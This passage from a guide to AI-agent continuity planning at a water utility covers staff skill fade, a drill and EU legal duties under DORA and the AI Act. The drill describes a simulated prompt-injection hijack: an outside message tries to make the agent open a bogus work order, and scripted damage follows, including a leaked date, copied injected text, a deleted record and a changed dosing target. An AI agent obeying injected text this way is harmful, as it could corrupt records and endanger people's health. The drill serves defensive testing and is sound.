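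Handling only urgent tickets is therefore suitable for a short outage, but the utility needs five people for a longer one. The plan names them and their deputies, and gives them accounts and written instructions that work without the agent. If the plan is only that "staff will take over", it can fail on the first night, when the only operator on duty is already covering three plants.

The calculation also assumes that staff can still handle six tickets an hour. Skills fade when people stop using them, as CISA and its partners warned about AI in industrial systems. After a year in which the agent handled every ticket, staff may have forgotten which faults recur and how to find the right records, and recent hires may never have learned. At four tickets an hour, the same work takes 60 person-hours, and the utility needs eight people instead of five.

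The tickets that still reach staff may give them poor practice, because an agent tends to pass on unusual cases. Dosing has the same problem, since an operator may have to set the target by hand for the first time in months on a night when the river changes and the analysers disagree.

The utility therefore has each named employee handle 24 ordinary tickets by hand every month, which takes about four hours at the normal rate. The managers record how long the tickets take and recalculate the staffing from the measured rate. Operators also practise dosing on the simulator.

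### A drill from injection to restoration

The sample policy in NIST's guide requires an organisation to test its recovery plan and staff every year. The utility's drill covers a hijack from start to finish, with a simulator in place of the dosing equipment. Only the organiser and one supervisor know when it will start, and the supervisor can end it if a real emergency occurs.

1. The organiser sends a harmless message from an outside account, which tries to make the agent open a work order for a pump that does not exist. A current model will probably ignore it. If so, a script makes the request in the agent's name so that the drill can continue.
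2. Over the next two days, the script creates more harmless damage. It sends a wrong date to a test address, copies the injected text into a work order, deletes a test record and changes the target in the simulator. The organiser keeps a sealed list.
3. Staff notice the problem and stop the agent. The organiser records how long this took from the first bad action.
4. The fallbacks run for a full shift, and staff handle tickets by hand.
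5. Staff carry out the recovery procedure and restore the deleted record from a backup. They then compare the damage they found with the sealed list.
6. The supervisor and an engineer approve the agent's return. The drill ends when the agent is again doing its ordinary work with its normal permissions.

The times show whether the utility can meet its recovery objectives, and the sealed list shows whether staff can find damage that no alarm reports. For example, if staff restore the test record but miss the text in the work order, the agent could read that text on its first morning back in service. The utility would then need a better search before it could trust the recovery procedure.

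Some drills should simulate an outage without an attack. For example, the organiser could switch the agent off on a Friday evening without warning, much as Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5. This tests whether the named employees answer their phones and can log in.

### Legal duties in the EU

Some organisations must make these preparations by law. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since 17 January 2025. It covers a bank whose agent handles payments, but not a water utility.

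Article 11 of that Act requires firms to have continuity and recovery plans, including a business impact analysis. They must test the plans at least once a year and after substantial changes to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include cyberattacks and switches to backup systems. A bank that gives an agent control of payments should therefore expect to test its plans again.

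Article 12, on backups and recovery, requires firms to set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function. When they restore data using their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the source system. Firms must also check the data's integrity after an incident, which matters after a hijack because the latest backup may contain the damage.

Articles 14 and 15 of the EU's AI Act set relevant requirements for high-risk AI systems, but they do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them without changing their wording. The National Law Review reports that the date for critical infrastructure moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, an annotated version of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028.

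The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text on human oversight. Besides the stop procedure, a provider must enable the people overseeing a system to notice anomalies and to disregard, override or reverse its output, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

Article 15 deals with accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. According to the summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk systems should withstand errors and faults, and their providers should prevent attacks such as data poisoning and adversarial examples. The article itself mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve robustness. The amendment also lets some systems meet the cybersecurity requirements by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, another EU law, but the duties on oversight and robustness still apply.

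If the utility were in the EU, its managers would need to know whether the agent is high-risk. AI systems used in water supply are high-risk if they are safety components. Recital 7 of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) excludes systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, and the managers might argue that small dose adjustments are performance optimisation.

But under the amended Article 6, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. The managers could again cite the monitor and the interlock, but a regulator might not accept this, since a wrong chlorine target can make people ill if those protections fail too. The cautious course is to treat the dosing part of the agent as high-risk and have the oversight and fallback arrangements ready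 by 2 December 2027. Because the utility built the agent for its own use, it would probably have the duties of both a provider and a user.
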